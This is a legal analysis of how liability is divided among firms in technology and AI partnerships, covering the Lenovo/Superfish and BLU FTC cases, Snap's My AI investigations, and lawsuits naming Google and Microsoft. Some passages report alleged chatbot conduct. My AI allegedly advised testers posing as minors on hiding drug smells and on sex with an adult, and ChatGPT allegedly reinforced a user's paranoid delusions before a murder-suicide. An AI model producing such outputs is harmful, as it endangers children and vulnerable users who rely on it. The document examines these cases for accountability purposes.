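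### What Lenovo knew and didn't check

Superfish told Lenovo that it was using Komodia's tool and warned that antivirus companies might flag or block it. The FTC alleged that Lenovo approved the tool without asking for more information. Cobbe and colleagues worried about firms that can't see past their direct suppliers, but Lenovo had been told about its supplier's supplier.

According to the FTC, Lenovo had no written security standards for other companies' software on its laptops. It didn't ask Superfish about its security practices or tests, require security measures by contract, or adequately test the program. The FTC alleged that Lenovo could have found the flaws with "readily available and relatively low-cost security measures."

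In September 2014, a security researcher told Lenovo that VisualDiscovery had problems with encrypted sites. Lenovo began installing a safer version in December, but it didn't update the laptops it had already sold and kept shipping others with the original version. More than 750,000 people in the United States bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, and over half of them got the original version.

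Researchers published the flaws on February 19, 2015, and Lenovo stopped shipping the program around then. Stores still sold some of the affected laptops as late as June. Uninstalling VisualDiscovery didn't remove the danger, because Superfish stayed on the list of trusted issuers until the owner ran a special removal tool.

It is unclear whether criminals ever used the flaws. Some buyers complained of bank or credit card fraud within months of their purchase, but the FTC didn't trace any of it to VisualDiscovery in its complaint. Lenovo said it knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws to access a user's communications, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tech firm to pay $3.5M in settlement over preloaded software*.

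### Deception and unfairness by the seller

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC brought three charges against Lenovo:

| Charge | What Lenovo allegedly did |
|---|---|
| Deceptive failure to disclose | Told users that VisualDiscovery would help them find similar products at the best prices, but not that it would intercept their traffic and send browsing data to Superfish |
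| Unfair preinstallation | Installed software that intercepted traffic, without adequate notice or informed consent |
| Unfair security practices | Failed to take reasonable steps to assess and address the risks of other companies' software on its laptops |

The FTC accused Lenovo of misleading its own customers, choosing to install Superfish's program, and failing to check it. None of these charges depends on who wrote the code, and the FTC didn't treat Lenovo as automatically liable for Superfish's mistakes. Superfish wasn't a party to the case, and River Cities' Reader described it as defunct by the time of the settlement.

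A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decision. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must instead show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC's two commissioners disagreed about when a seller's silence is deceptive. Maureen Ohlhausen, the acting chairman, argued in a statement in the Federal Register (2017) that sellers don't have to disclose everything a buyer might want to know. She said silence generally deceives when a seller tells a half-truth or when the product falls short of what buyers take for granted, as with a normal-looking car that can't go faster than 35 miles per hour. Offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for use and "free of gross safety hazards."

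The other commissioner, Terrell McSweeny, wanted to add the pop-up ads and slower browsing to the deception charge. Ohlhausen thought people expect advertising software to be irritating.

Ohlhausen's test is hard to apply to a chatbot. A chatbot that encourages a child to meet an adult stranger would probably count as a gross safety hazard, but one that flatters its users may be closer to her example of an annoyingly loud seatbelt warning, which a car dealer doesn't have to disclose. Many harmful answers fall between these, and a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes makes it harder for people to claim they expected better.

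### The settlements with Lenovo and BLU

Lenovo neither admitted nor denied the charges. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2017) bars the company from misrepresenting preinstalled software that injects ads or sends personal information to others. Lenovo must get the user's explicit consent before such software runs, and it can't explain the software only in a privacy policy or terms of use.

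Lenovo must also run a security program for the applications it preinstalls. This includes choosing suppliers that can maintain adequate security and requiring them by contract to do so. An independent professional has to assess the program after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years.

According to Next TV's *Lenovo Settles FTC Pop-Up Ad Software Complaint*, the FTC didn't fine Lenovo because it can't impose civil penalties for a first offense. It could seek up to $40,654 for each violation of the final order. The states did receive a total of $3.5 million, according to the State of Connecticut's *Connecticut Leads $3.5M Multistate Settlement with Lenovo* (2017). That is less than $5 for each laptop sold with the program.

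In April 2018, the FTC settled a similar case with BLU, a phone maker in Florida. BLU had hired the Chinese company ADUPS to deliver security and operating system updates. ADUPS's software had full administrative access to the phones and sent personal data, including text messages, to servers in China, according to LexBlog. BLU had promised in its privacy policy that suppliers could use personal information only to perform their services.

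When the data collection became public in November 2016, BLU announced that ADUPS had stopped. But the FTC alleged that BLU let ADUPS keep operating on older phones "without adequate oversight," Android Police (2018) reported. The case also named BLU's president and co-owner, Samuel Ohev-Zion. As with Lenovo, the FTC required a security program and outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

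The BLU case is closer to an AI partnership in one respect. ADUPS still had a role after the sale, so a single check before launch wouldn't have been enough to keep BLU's privacy promise.

### Snapchat adds a chatbot

Regulators had an early chance to apply such ideas to an AI model with Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. Snap, which makes Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It released My AI to paying subscribers on February 27 and to all UK users on April 19. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT technology but is part of Snap's product, so it is a built-in integration.

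The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, investigated the launch. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) contains an unusually detailed account of who does what:

| Part of a My AI conversation | Company |
|---|---|
| Developing the model and generating the answer | OpenAI |
| Writing instructions for how My AI should respond | Snap |
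| Adding the user's earlier questions, age group and, with permission, city | Snap |
| Checking the answer against a list of terms and withholding it if one appears | Snap |
| Answering some sensitive questions with vetted information | Snap |
| Generating ads for the answers | Microsoft, on Snap's behalf |
| Warning users and giving parents controls | Snap |

The ICO blacked out the wording of Snap's instructions in the published version, so outsiders still can't judge how good they were.

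Snap sometimes releases new features to subscribers first to see how they react. But from March 1 to April 18, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17.

### The UK investigation

UK law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. Snap met the ICO on April 20, 2023, the day after the full UK launch. When the ICO asked for the risk assessment, Snap replied that it was "not minded to share it at this stage." The ICO obtained it by issuing a formal notice.

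On October 6, the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap's assessments were inadequate. It proposed to order Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had completed an adequate assessment, which could have meant suspending the chatbot. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in the year My AI launched, according to PYMNTS's *Snap Faces Potential Suspension of AI Chatbot in UK*.

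Snap had written four versions of its assessment by then. All four rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high even after safeguards. That rating required Snap to consult the ICO before going ahead, but it hadn't. Snap said it had meant "medium" and had copied the mistake from one version to the next, and a senior executive supported this explanation in a signed statement. The ICO accepted it but remarked that the error had survived a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous."

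Snap submitted a fifth version on November 22, 2023. That version listed seven risks, including harmful or misleading answers, and specific protections for teenagers. Snap tells OpenAI's model which users are under 18 so it can respond suitably, and parents can see whether their child is using My AI. Snap later let parents turn it off.

The ICO closed the case on May 21, 2024, without an enforcement notice. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market. Snap's assessment had not met the legal standard until November 22, almost nine months after the first release.

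The ICO decided only that Snap had now considered the risks in enough detail. It expressly declined to endorse several of Snap's conclusions or to rule on the company's wider compliance. It also didn't decide whether My AI gave teenagers safe answers, which even an excellent risk assessment wouldn't guarantee.

### The US complaint that stayed secret

On January 16, 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department. Its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) mentions alleged "risks and harms to young users" but gives no details. The FTC had first checked whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement, then looked into other possible violations. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025), the FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department if the case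 involves a breach of a settlement or if the FTC wants civil penalties.

The three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral, while the other two, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, were absent from the meeting. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), Ferguson called the meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He couldn't give detailed reasons because the complaint was confidential. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

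Snap told ConsumerAffairs that the complaint was "based on inaccuracies." *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe* (Swift, 2025) reported that the company was still warning investors about the matter in August 2025. In May 2026, the FTC's web page for the case, *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. Snap, Inc., a corporation, Defendant*, still listed only the two statements from January 2025, and there was no public sign that the Justice Department had filed the complaint.

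West Virginia's attorney general sued Snap on November 5, 2026, alleging that it rushed My AI to minors without adequate safety testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state cites tests reported by The Washington Post. In one, My AI told a tester posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. In another, it gave a tester posing as a 12-year-old tips for a first sexual encounter with a 31-year-old man.

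The state also accuses Snap of deception. It alleges that Snap's privacy policy told users the company didn't share private communications with service providers, although My AI sends users' questions to OpenAI. As in the BLU case, a seller's promise about data can be false because of what its supplier receives. The state also alleges that My AI can get a child's location even in Ghost Mode, which hides it from friends. Snap could reply that the setting concerns only friends, but a court might ask whether a 13-year-old would understand that. The state hasn't yet proved any of these allegations.

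### Why Snap and not OpenAI?

In the UK, the main reason was Snap's legal role as the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. Data protection law requires the controller to assess risks. The ICO found that Snap was the only controller for My AI and described OpenAI as a processor. But in reaching that view, it considered whether Snap's UK subsidiary shared control and didn't closely examine how much OpenAI decided for itself.

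The FTC hasn't explained its choice, so the reasons given here are partly inferred. Snap was already under an FTC order, which gave the agency a reason to investigate and possibly a route to penalties. Snap also dealt with the users, knew how old they claimed to be, and made the promises about the app. To charge OpenAI with deception, the FTC would have had to show that OpenAI misled Snapchat's users through what it told them or left out. An unfairness charge doesn't require a misleading statement or omission, so the FTC could perhaps have accused OpenAI of supplying a model without adequate protection for children. It would still have had to show that OpenAI's conduct, and not just Snap's use of the model, caused the injury.

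Starting with Snap was also practical because Snap could rewrite the instructions, block answers or withdraw the chatbot without OpenAI's help. The ICO's provisional notice was enough to get a much better assessment from Snap within seven weeks.

Still, Snap's protection for teenagers relies on OpenAI's model. Snap can tell the model that a user is under 18, but it can't retrain the model if its responses sometimes don't reflect this. A regulator that questions only Snap may never find out whether OpenAI tested for this fault, or whether it affects other companies that use the model.

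Regulators pursued model developers more directly in 2026, though the best-known actions were based on the developers' own conduct. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order restricting how OpenAI develops models would also affect the products of companies that use those models.

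The FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation into AI safety incidents. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Some of those documents may concern models inside other companies' products, but the FTC hasn't announced any charges involving such models.

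### How far the precedents reach

The FTC settled its cases against Lenovo and BLU, so its orders bind only those who agreed to them, and no court decided whether the FTC's theory was right. The orders show other companies what the FTC might consider unreasonable, but those companies could contest the same charges in court.

Even Lenovo's duties have large gaps. The order covers personal computers but not phones, and it exempts operating systems and any software that comes with them. If Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows, the order doesn't require Lenovo to assess it, even on a Lenovo laptop. The consent rule also exempts data that a program needs to do what the user asks. A preinstalled chatbot could therefore send a question to its developer without the special consent that VisualDiscovery would have needed, as long as it used the data only to answer the question or for another exempt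 purpose.

Adware is also easier to test than a language model. VisualDiscovery put the same key on every laptop, so a competent tester needed to examine only one laptop. A chatbot's faults, like those of Copilot Designer's image generator, may appear only after many attempts, and it would be hard to call a company unreasonable for missing a rare one. But reporters found My AI's alleged faults by posing as children, an easy and obvious test for an app popular with teenagers. The FTC's argument about low-cost checks would work much better for those faults.

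An unfairness charge is also harder to prove against a chatbot because a chatbot can be useful to millions of people and harmful to a few. VisualDiscovery's hidden interception offered buyers almost nothing in return for the risk. Users can also see a chatbot and decide not to use it, though people without a paid subscription couldn't remove My AI from the top of their chat list. Snap has also suggested that the case against My AI raises First Amendment problems, an argument Lenovo couldn't plausibly have made about intercepting bank traffic.

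The FTC's priorities have also changed. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal isn't final, but it could make a platform's choices harder. A platform might face a charge like West Virginia's if it adds too few instructions to another company's model, but it might have to explain to the FTC any instructions it adds to satisfy a state law.

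## Lawsuits that name the partner: Google and Microsoft as defendants

Regulators have mostly questioned the company whose name is on the product. Families who sue over a death have reasons to also sue its partners, since a court can hold several companies responsible and the one closest to the user may not have much money. Google became a defendant in a Florida lawsuit over a chatbot that another company ran, and Microsoft became a defendant in a California lawsuit. No jury has heard either case, so most of what is known about the partners' conduct comes from the plaintiffs.

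### Google and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* go ahead, including those against Google. As in the early ruling on Delta's claims against CrowdStrike, she took the plaintiff's alleged facts as true.

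Garcia traces Google's role to before the app existed. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that people would "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text. But Google encouraged the two to stay and keep developing the technology.

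According to Garcia, the founders started work on their own company while still at Google. She also alleged "on information and belief," meaning without direct proof, that they first built Character.AI's underlying model there. They left Google in November 2021 and launched the app about a year later. In May 2023, Google began supplying the company with computing power in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model and brought both founders back to Google. The deal came after Sewell's death, so it can't have contributed to it, but Garcia used it as evidence of how close the companies were.

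### Google as the maker of a part

Under US product liability law, a company that makes a part can be liable for harm from someone else's finished product. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the rule from a 2002 Florida appeals case, which drew on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A supplier is liable in either of two situations:

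- its part is defective and causes the harm
- it substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Conway first considered whether Google had supplied a part. She found it sufficient that Garcia alleged Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Google wouldn't have supplied a part if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. On that point, Conway cited a case in which brand-name drug companies weren't a generic drugmaker's suppliers just because it used the same label.

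Conway then considered whether Google had substantially participated in the integration. Garcia alleged that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product," and Conway thought such heavy involvement supported the claim. She contrasted it with a case in which a car seat maker had designed its seats together with the carmaker Saturn. That court didn't consider this substantial participation, because most parts have to fit into some finished product.

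This is probably the weakest step in the ruling. Chips don't determine what a character tells a teenager, and renting them out is different from building a model into an app. If supplying essential computing power were enough, a cloud company might share responsibility for every model it runs. At trial, Google could have argued that it shaped the finished product less than the seat maker had.

The component rule also requires a product, and courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Age checks are part of the app, so it would be hard to blame a supplier for leaving them out. Conway's reasoning about Google relied instead on the model's humanlike behavior. She wasn't prepared to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's output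 was speech under the First Amendment.

### Google as a knowing helper

Garcia also argued that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to allege that Character Technologies did something wrong, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. Alleging that Google should have known would not have been enough. In one earlier case, a claim survived against a bank whose own investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. Courts have rejected similar claims against banks that only overlooked warning signs.

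Conway found that Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support the inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The strength of this inference depends on the claim that the two models were closely related, because Google could have known a great deal about LaMDA's faults without knowing much about a different model that another company had trained.

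In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists who used the site like everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly adapted its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer that sells every customer the same service will be safer from such claims than one that builds a custom product for a partner, as Google did for Apple.

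### Google's reply and the settlement

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson Jose Castaneda said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it," according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025). The component theory would have failed if Google could have proved that it did not create, design, or manage any component of the app.

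Matt Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a parts manufacturer for supplying digital infrastructure, as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That was fair, since the ruling was unusual, but Conway had decided only that Garcia could try to prove her case. In January 2026, Garcia, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle without disclosing the terms, so no jury will decide how much of Character.AI came from Google. Other judges are free to disagree with Conway.

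### Microsoft and the death of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut home they shared, and then himself. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months and believed people were conspiring against him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco that December. Courthouse News Service's *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports the estate's claim that ChatGPT confirmed and expanded these delusions. When Soelberg became suspicious of a blinking printer, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was a surveillance device and that his mother knew about it.

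The estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. It mainly claims that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people of the danger. According to Fortune (2025), the estate also alleges that Microsoft approved a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety tests short.

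Soelberg used ChatGPT rather than Copilot, so Microsoft didn't distribute the model to him. The claim depends on Microsoft's part in approving the release, presumably through the joint safety board. The estate would probably have to show that Microsoft could have delayed the release, that it knew about the shortened tests, and that fuller tests would have made a difference.

The last point may be the hardest to prove. The model was GPT-4o, and a year after its release, the tests OpenAI used to approve updates still didn't include one for sycophancy, so a few more weeks of its usual testing in 2024 might have missed the fault too. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times before August 2025, so Soelberg may have talked to a version quite different from the one Microsoft allegedly approved. It isn't known whether Microsoft reviewed those updates.

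OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the court filings. It added that it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to emotional distress. Microsoft didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

In an order dated February 3, 2026 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*), Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped the estate's suit with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and the estate had opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 suits until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause, no defendant could continue to challenge a complaint, so Microsoft couldn't ask the court to throw out the claim against it. California's Judicial Council has since ordered the coordination, according to *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent other plaintiffs. There has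 been no public sign of a ruling on the claim against Microsoft.

Grouping the cases could draw attention away from Microsoft's role. The lawyers who requested the grouping argued that their cases involved "the same group of defendants," meaning OpenAI's companies and Altman. The coordinating judge will probably first address the questions that all the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product.

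Soelberg's estate filed its own federal lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, but apparently not against Microsoft. OpenAI asked the court to pause or dismiss the suit because of the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). Seeborg reasoned that a duty to warn depends on which risk the company knew about, and that the risk of a user harming himself may differ from the risk of him harming someone else, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Microsoft could similarly argue that even if it knew OpenAI had cut its tests short, it didn't know ChatGPT could turn a user against a relative.

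At least one other plaintiff makes a similar accusation. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes a suit filed in March for a Pennsylvania woman who blames ChatGPT for severe psychiatric harm. The suit accuses both OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing the product to market without adequate safeguards.

### The component rule in Siri and Copilot

The component rule was made for physical parts, and it is uncertain how courts will apply it to language models. If they follow the Florida ruling, the likely results for the two kinds of integration look like this:

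| Cause of the harm | Hand-off: ChatGPT in Siri | Built-in: an OpenAI model in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in the model | OpenAI is exposed; Apple could argue that it only passed on the question | OpenAI is exposed as the maker of the part, and Microsoft as the maker of the product |
| The way the platform connects or instructs the model | Apple is exposed; OpenAI is too if it took a substantial part in the integration | Microsoft is exposed; OpenAI is too if it took a substantial part in the integration |

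Suppose Microsoft tells OpenAI's model to keep every answer under 50 words. A user asks about two medicines, and the model leaves out the warning that they are dangerous together, which it would have included in a longer answer. The model itself works as intended, but combining it with Microsoft's instruction makes the answer unsafe. OpenAI would probably not be liable under the component rule if it had only supplied the model. If its engineers had helped Microsoft write and test the instruction, the injured user could argue that OpenAI had substantially participated in the integration.

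A user might photograph a bottle of cleaning fluid and ask Siri whether it is safe to mix with bleach. If Siri's software passes the question to ChatGPT without the photo, ChatGPT may give a reasonable answer about the wrong product. That would be a fault in the connection, which Apple controls. But if ChatGPT had the photo and still gave dangerous advice, Apple would say that it had clearly named another company's service and asked the user's permission to use it.

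That defense might not be enough, because US product liability law often covers companies that sell or distribute a defective product as well as the one that made it. A court would have to decide whether Apple distributes ChatGPT or merely provides access to it. Apple's argument would be weaker if its own software had suggested using ChatGPT for the question.

Apple's deal with Google raises the question of what counts as a part. If Google only let Apple train models on Gemini's answers, Google could compare itself to the brand-name drug companies whose labels others used. But Google also worked with Apple on custom models and runs one of them on Google's own machines, which is closer to what Garcia alleged. If Apple's largest model contains Google's parameters, a court could easily regard them as a part that Google supplied.

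### When safety work becomes evidence

Under the component rule, a supplier takes on more legal risk if it helps with the integration. That risk could discourage suppliers from helping, even though the engineers who know a model best may be the ones who can spot a dangerous instruction.

Knowledge can also count against a company. Google's staff studied LaMDA's risks, and Google cautiously declined to release the model. Garcia used the research as evidence that Google knew what it was helping to build. The aiding and abetting claim requires actual knowledge, so a company that had never studied the model would have been safer from it.

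Suppose a platform's partner plans a release that has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A joint safety review would halve that chance. If the platform skips the review, a court would make it pay 10% of any loss. If it takes part, its share would rise to 50% because it helped approve the release.

| | Platform stays away | Platform joins the review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 10% | 5% |
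| Expected harm | $10 million | $5 million |
| Platform's share of the loss | 10% | 50% |
| Platform's expected cost | $1 million | $2.5 million |

The review would prevent $5 million of expected harm but cost the platform an extra $1.5 million, even if the review itself were free. Joining would save the platform money only if its share stayed below 20%.

The problem is smaller for a built-in integration. Microsoft makes Copilot, so it would have difficulty avoiding responsibility for the product by staying ignorant. If its share of liability were 50% with or without a review, joining the review would reduce its expected cost from $5 million to $2.5 million. Staying uninvolved benefits a company most when it might allow the company to escape liability altogether, as it might for an investor, a cloud provider or the platform in a hand-off.

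Other rules discourage companies from staying ignorant. A negligence claim can succeed if a company should have known about a danger, and the FTC pursued Lenovo because Lenovo hadn't checked Superfish's program. The estate also alleges that Microsoft approved the release while knowing the tests were incomplete; it doesn't object to Microsoft reviewing the model. A company that demanded the missing tests, or voted against the release and kept a record of its vote, would be in a much better position.

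Lawmakers could reduce the remaining problem by limiting how plaintiffs use safety reviews. American courts often don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of fault, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. A similar rule could protect a company that acts on the flaws it finds, but it shouldn't protect one that approves the release anyway, because a review would then become an easy way to avoid liability.

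### A partner that can't pay

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

It isn't public whether Character Technologies gave Google an indemnity. If it did, the auction shows that the promise may be worth little. Suppose the company had promised to cover $50 million that Google paid to families, and creditors' claims, including Google's, totaled $160 million. If only the $32 million remained and creditors shared it in proportion to their claims, each would recover 20% of its claim. Google would get $10 million and bear the other $40 million.

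The real outcome could be worse, because lawyers and lenders with collateral usually get paid first. US bankruptcy law can also block a claim for reimbursement if the partner hasn't yet paid the victims.

Bankruptcy also gives injured people a stronger reason to sue the partner. In some states and for some claims, a court can make one liable company pay the full damages and leave it to recover the other companies' shares from them. Under such a rule, if Google had lost at trial alongside a bankrupt Character Technologies, it might have had to pay for both. Where each company pays only its own share, the family would lose whatever Character Technologies could not pay.

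This risk is greatest with small developers, many of which reach customers through the large cloud catalogues. A platform can ask them for insurance, money in escrow or a guarantee from a richer parent company. These protect the platform only up to the amount set aside, and they make it harder for small developers to get into the catalogue.

### Dividing the loss among contributors

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that courts can divide liability by tracing the human decisions behind an AI system. He describes five layers:

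1. setting the goal that the training rewards
2. choosing the data and training the model
3. deploying it, with system prompts and safeguards
4. the user's request
5. supervising the system afterwards.

At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether that decision contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large that party's share of the responsibility should be.

Nobody at OpenAI or Character Technologies chose the exact words a user received, and a company might use this as a defense. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker doesn't choose any particular roll, but it chooses the shape of the die and can estimate how often a dangerous result will come up. Unpredictability therefore doesn't excuse the company, although it may reduce the company's blame for any one answer.

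The proposal would divide liability between the firms in a partnership according to what each changed. If a platform removed a model's safeguards, some of the developer's liability would shift to the platform. A company like Google in the Garcia case, which allegedly supplied basic technology while knowing the risks, could be partly liable even if it did not deploy the app.

The main objection is that somebody has to prove each company's share, which Hilbert acknowledges is difficult. In the example of the two medicines, using a different model that kept the warning would have prevented all of the harm, and so would removing the word limit. Because the harm depended on both companies' contributions, a court can't decide how to divide the damages just by asking who caused it.

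One remedy Hilbert suggests comes from the US Superfund law on toxic waste sites, which in his account makes each contributor prove that it owes less. This would help people like Adams's executor, who says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history of Soelberg's chats. The companies have the logs, the test results and the contract, so it makes sense for them to bear the burden of proof. But their shares would be harder to prove than at a waste site, where the owners can count the barrels each company sent, because there is no comparable measure for a sentence that a model produced under another company's instructions.

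In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that courts won't be able to trace responsibility for AI agents, which act without a person approving each action, unless new records are kept. They also warn that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it wasn't careless, may lead companies to avoid agents altogether unless they can manage and insure the risk. Product liability in Europe is already strict in many cases. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or company and checks its actions as they happen. They are promoting their own design, so they have an interest in describing existing law as inadequate, but their point about records also applies to ordinary chatbots.

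Putting the burden of proof on the companies would give them a reason to keep such records. It could also make a small company pay because it kept poor records, even if it had done little harm.

A shared fund would avoid some of these arguments. The United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines and uses the money to compensate people the vaccines may have injured. According to Hilbert, about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert sees such funds as an addition to lawsuits rather than a replacement. An AI fund could pay a family even if the developer had gone bankrupt, without first deciding whether the developer or the platform was responsible. But if every company paid the same rate, a careful one would get no reward for preventing harm. A fair fund would have to charge more for models and products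 that cause more harm, which would bring back part of the question of who caused what.

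## What statutes require of each firm in the chain

Companies can negotiate indemnities and liability caps, but some statutory duties apply whatever their contracts say. The most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which sets rules for testing, documentation and reporting; the new Product Liability Directive, which determines who must compensate an injured person; and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers security flaws. The United States has no comparable federal law, and the main state laws apply to a few large model developers.

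The AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed several of them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). These dates matter most for partnerships:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for companies that release new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on certain systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent |
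| August 2, 2027 | The same model duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### What the developer owes the platform

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model or system its "provider," normally the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of its GPT models, which are general-purpose because they can do many kinds of tasks. Microsoft is a downstream provider because it builds Copilot on those models.

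Under the Act, a model's provider must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the model's intended tasks, the limits on its use, the technical requirements for integrating it, and information about the training data. The provider must keep this documentation up to date.

The developer must keep a separate file recording how it tested the model and what it found, but it has to show this file only to regulators, and only on request. The regulator is usually the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, so the AI Office can demand results that Microsoft would have to negotiate for. The duty to keep the documentation current doesn't include a minimum notice period before an update. A downstream provider that thinks the developer has broken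 these rules can complain to the AI Office under Article 89.

The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes that a model is among the most capable and poses this risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The provider must then test the model with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

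The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### How much retraining makes a platform the provider

A platform may train a developer's model further for its own product. The AI Act doesn't specify when this makes the platform the provider of a new model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the platform becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the further training used more than a third of the computing power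 that went into training the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and a platform uses another 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to adapt it. The threshold is a third of the original figure, or 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the platform is well below it.

The result changes if the developer keeps its training compute secret and the platform can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then replace the threshold with a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The same work now puts the platform above the threshold, so it probably counts as a provider. The platform therefore has a good reason to ask for a contract term that discloses the figure.

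A platform that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the platform also takes on the heavier duties.

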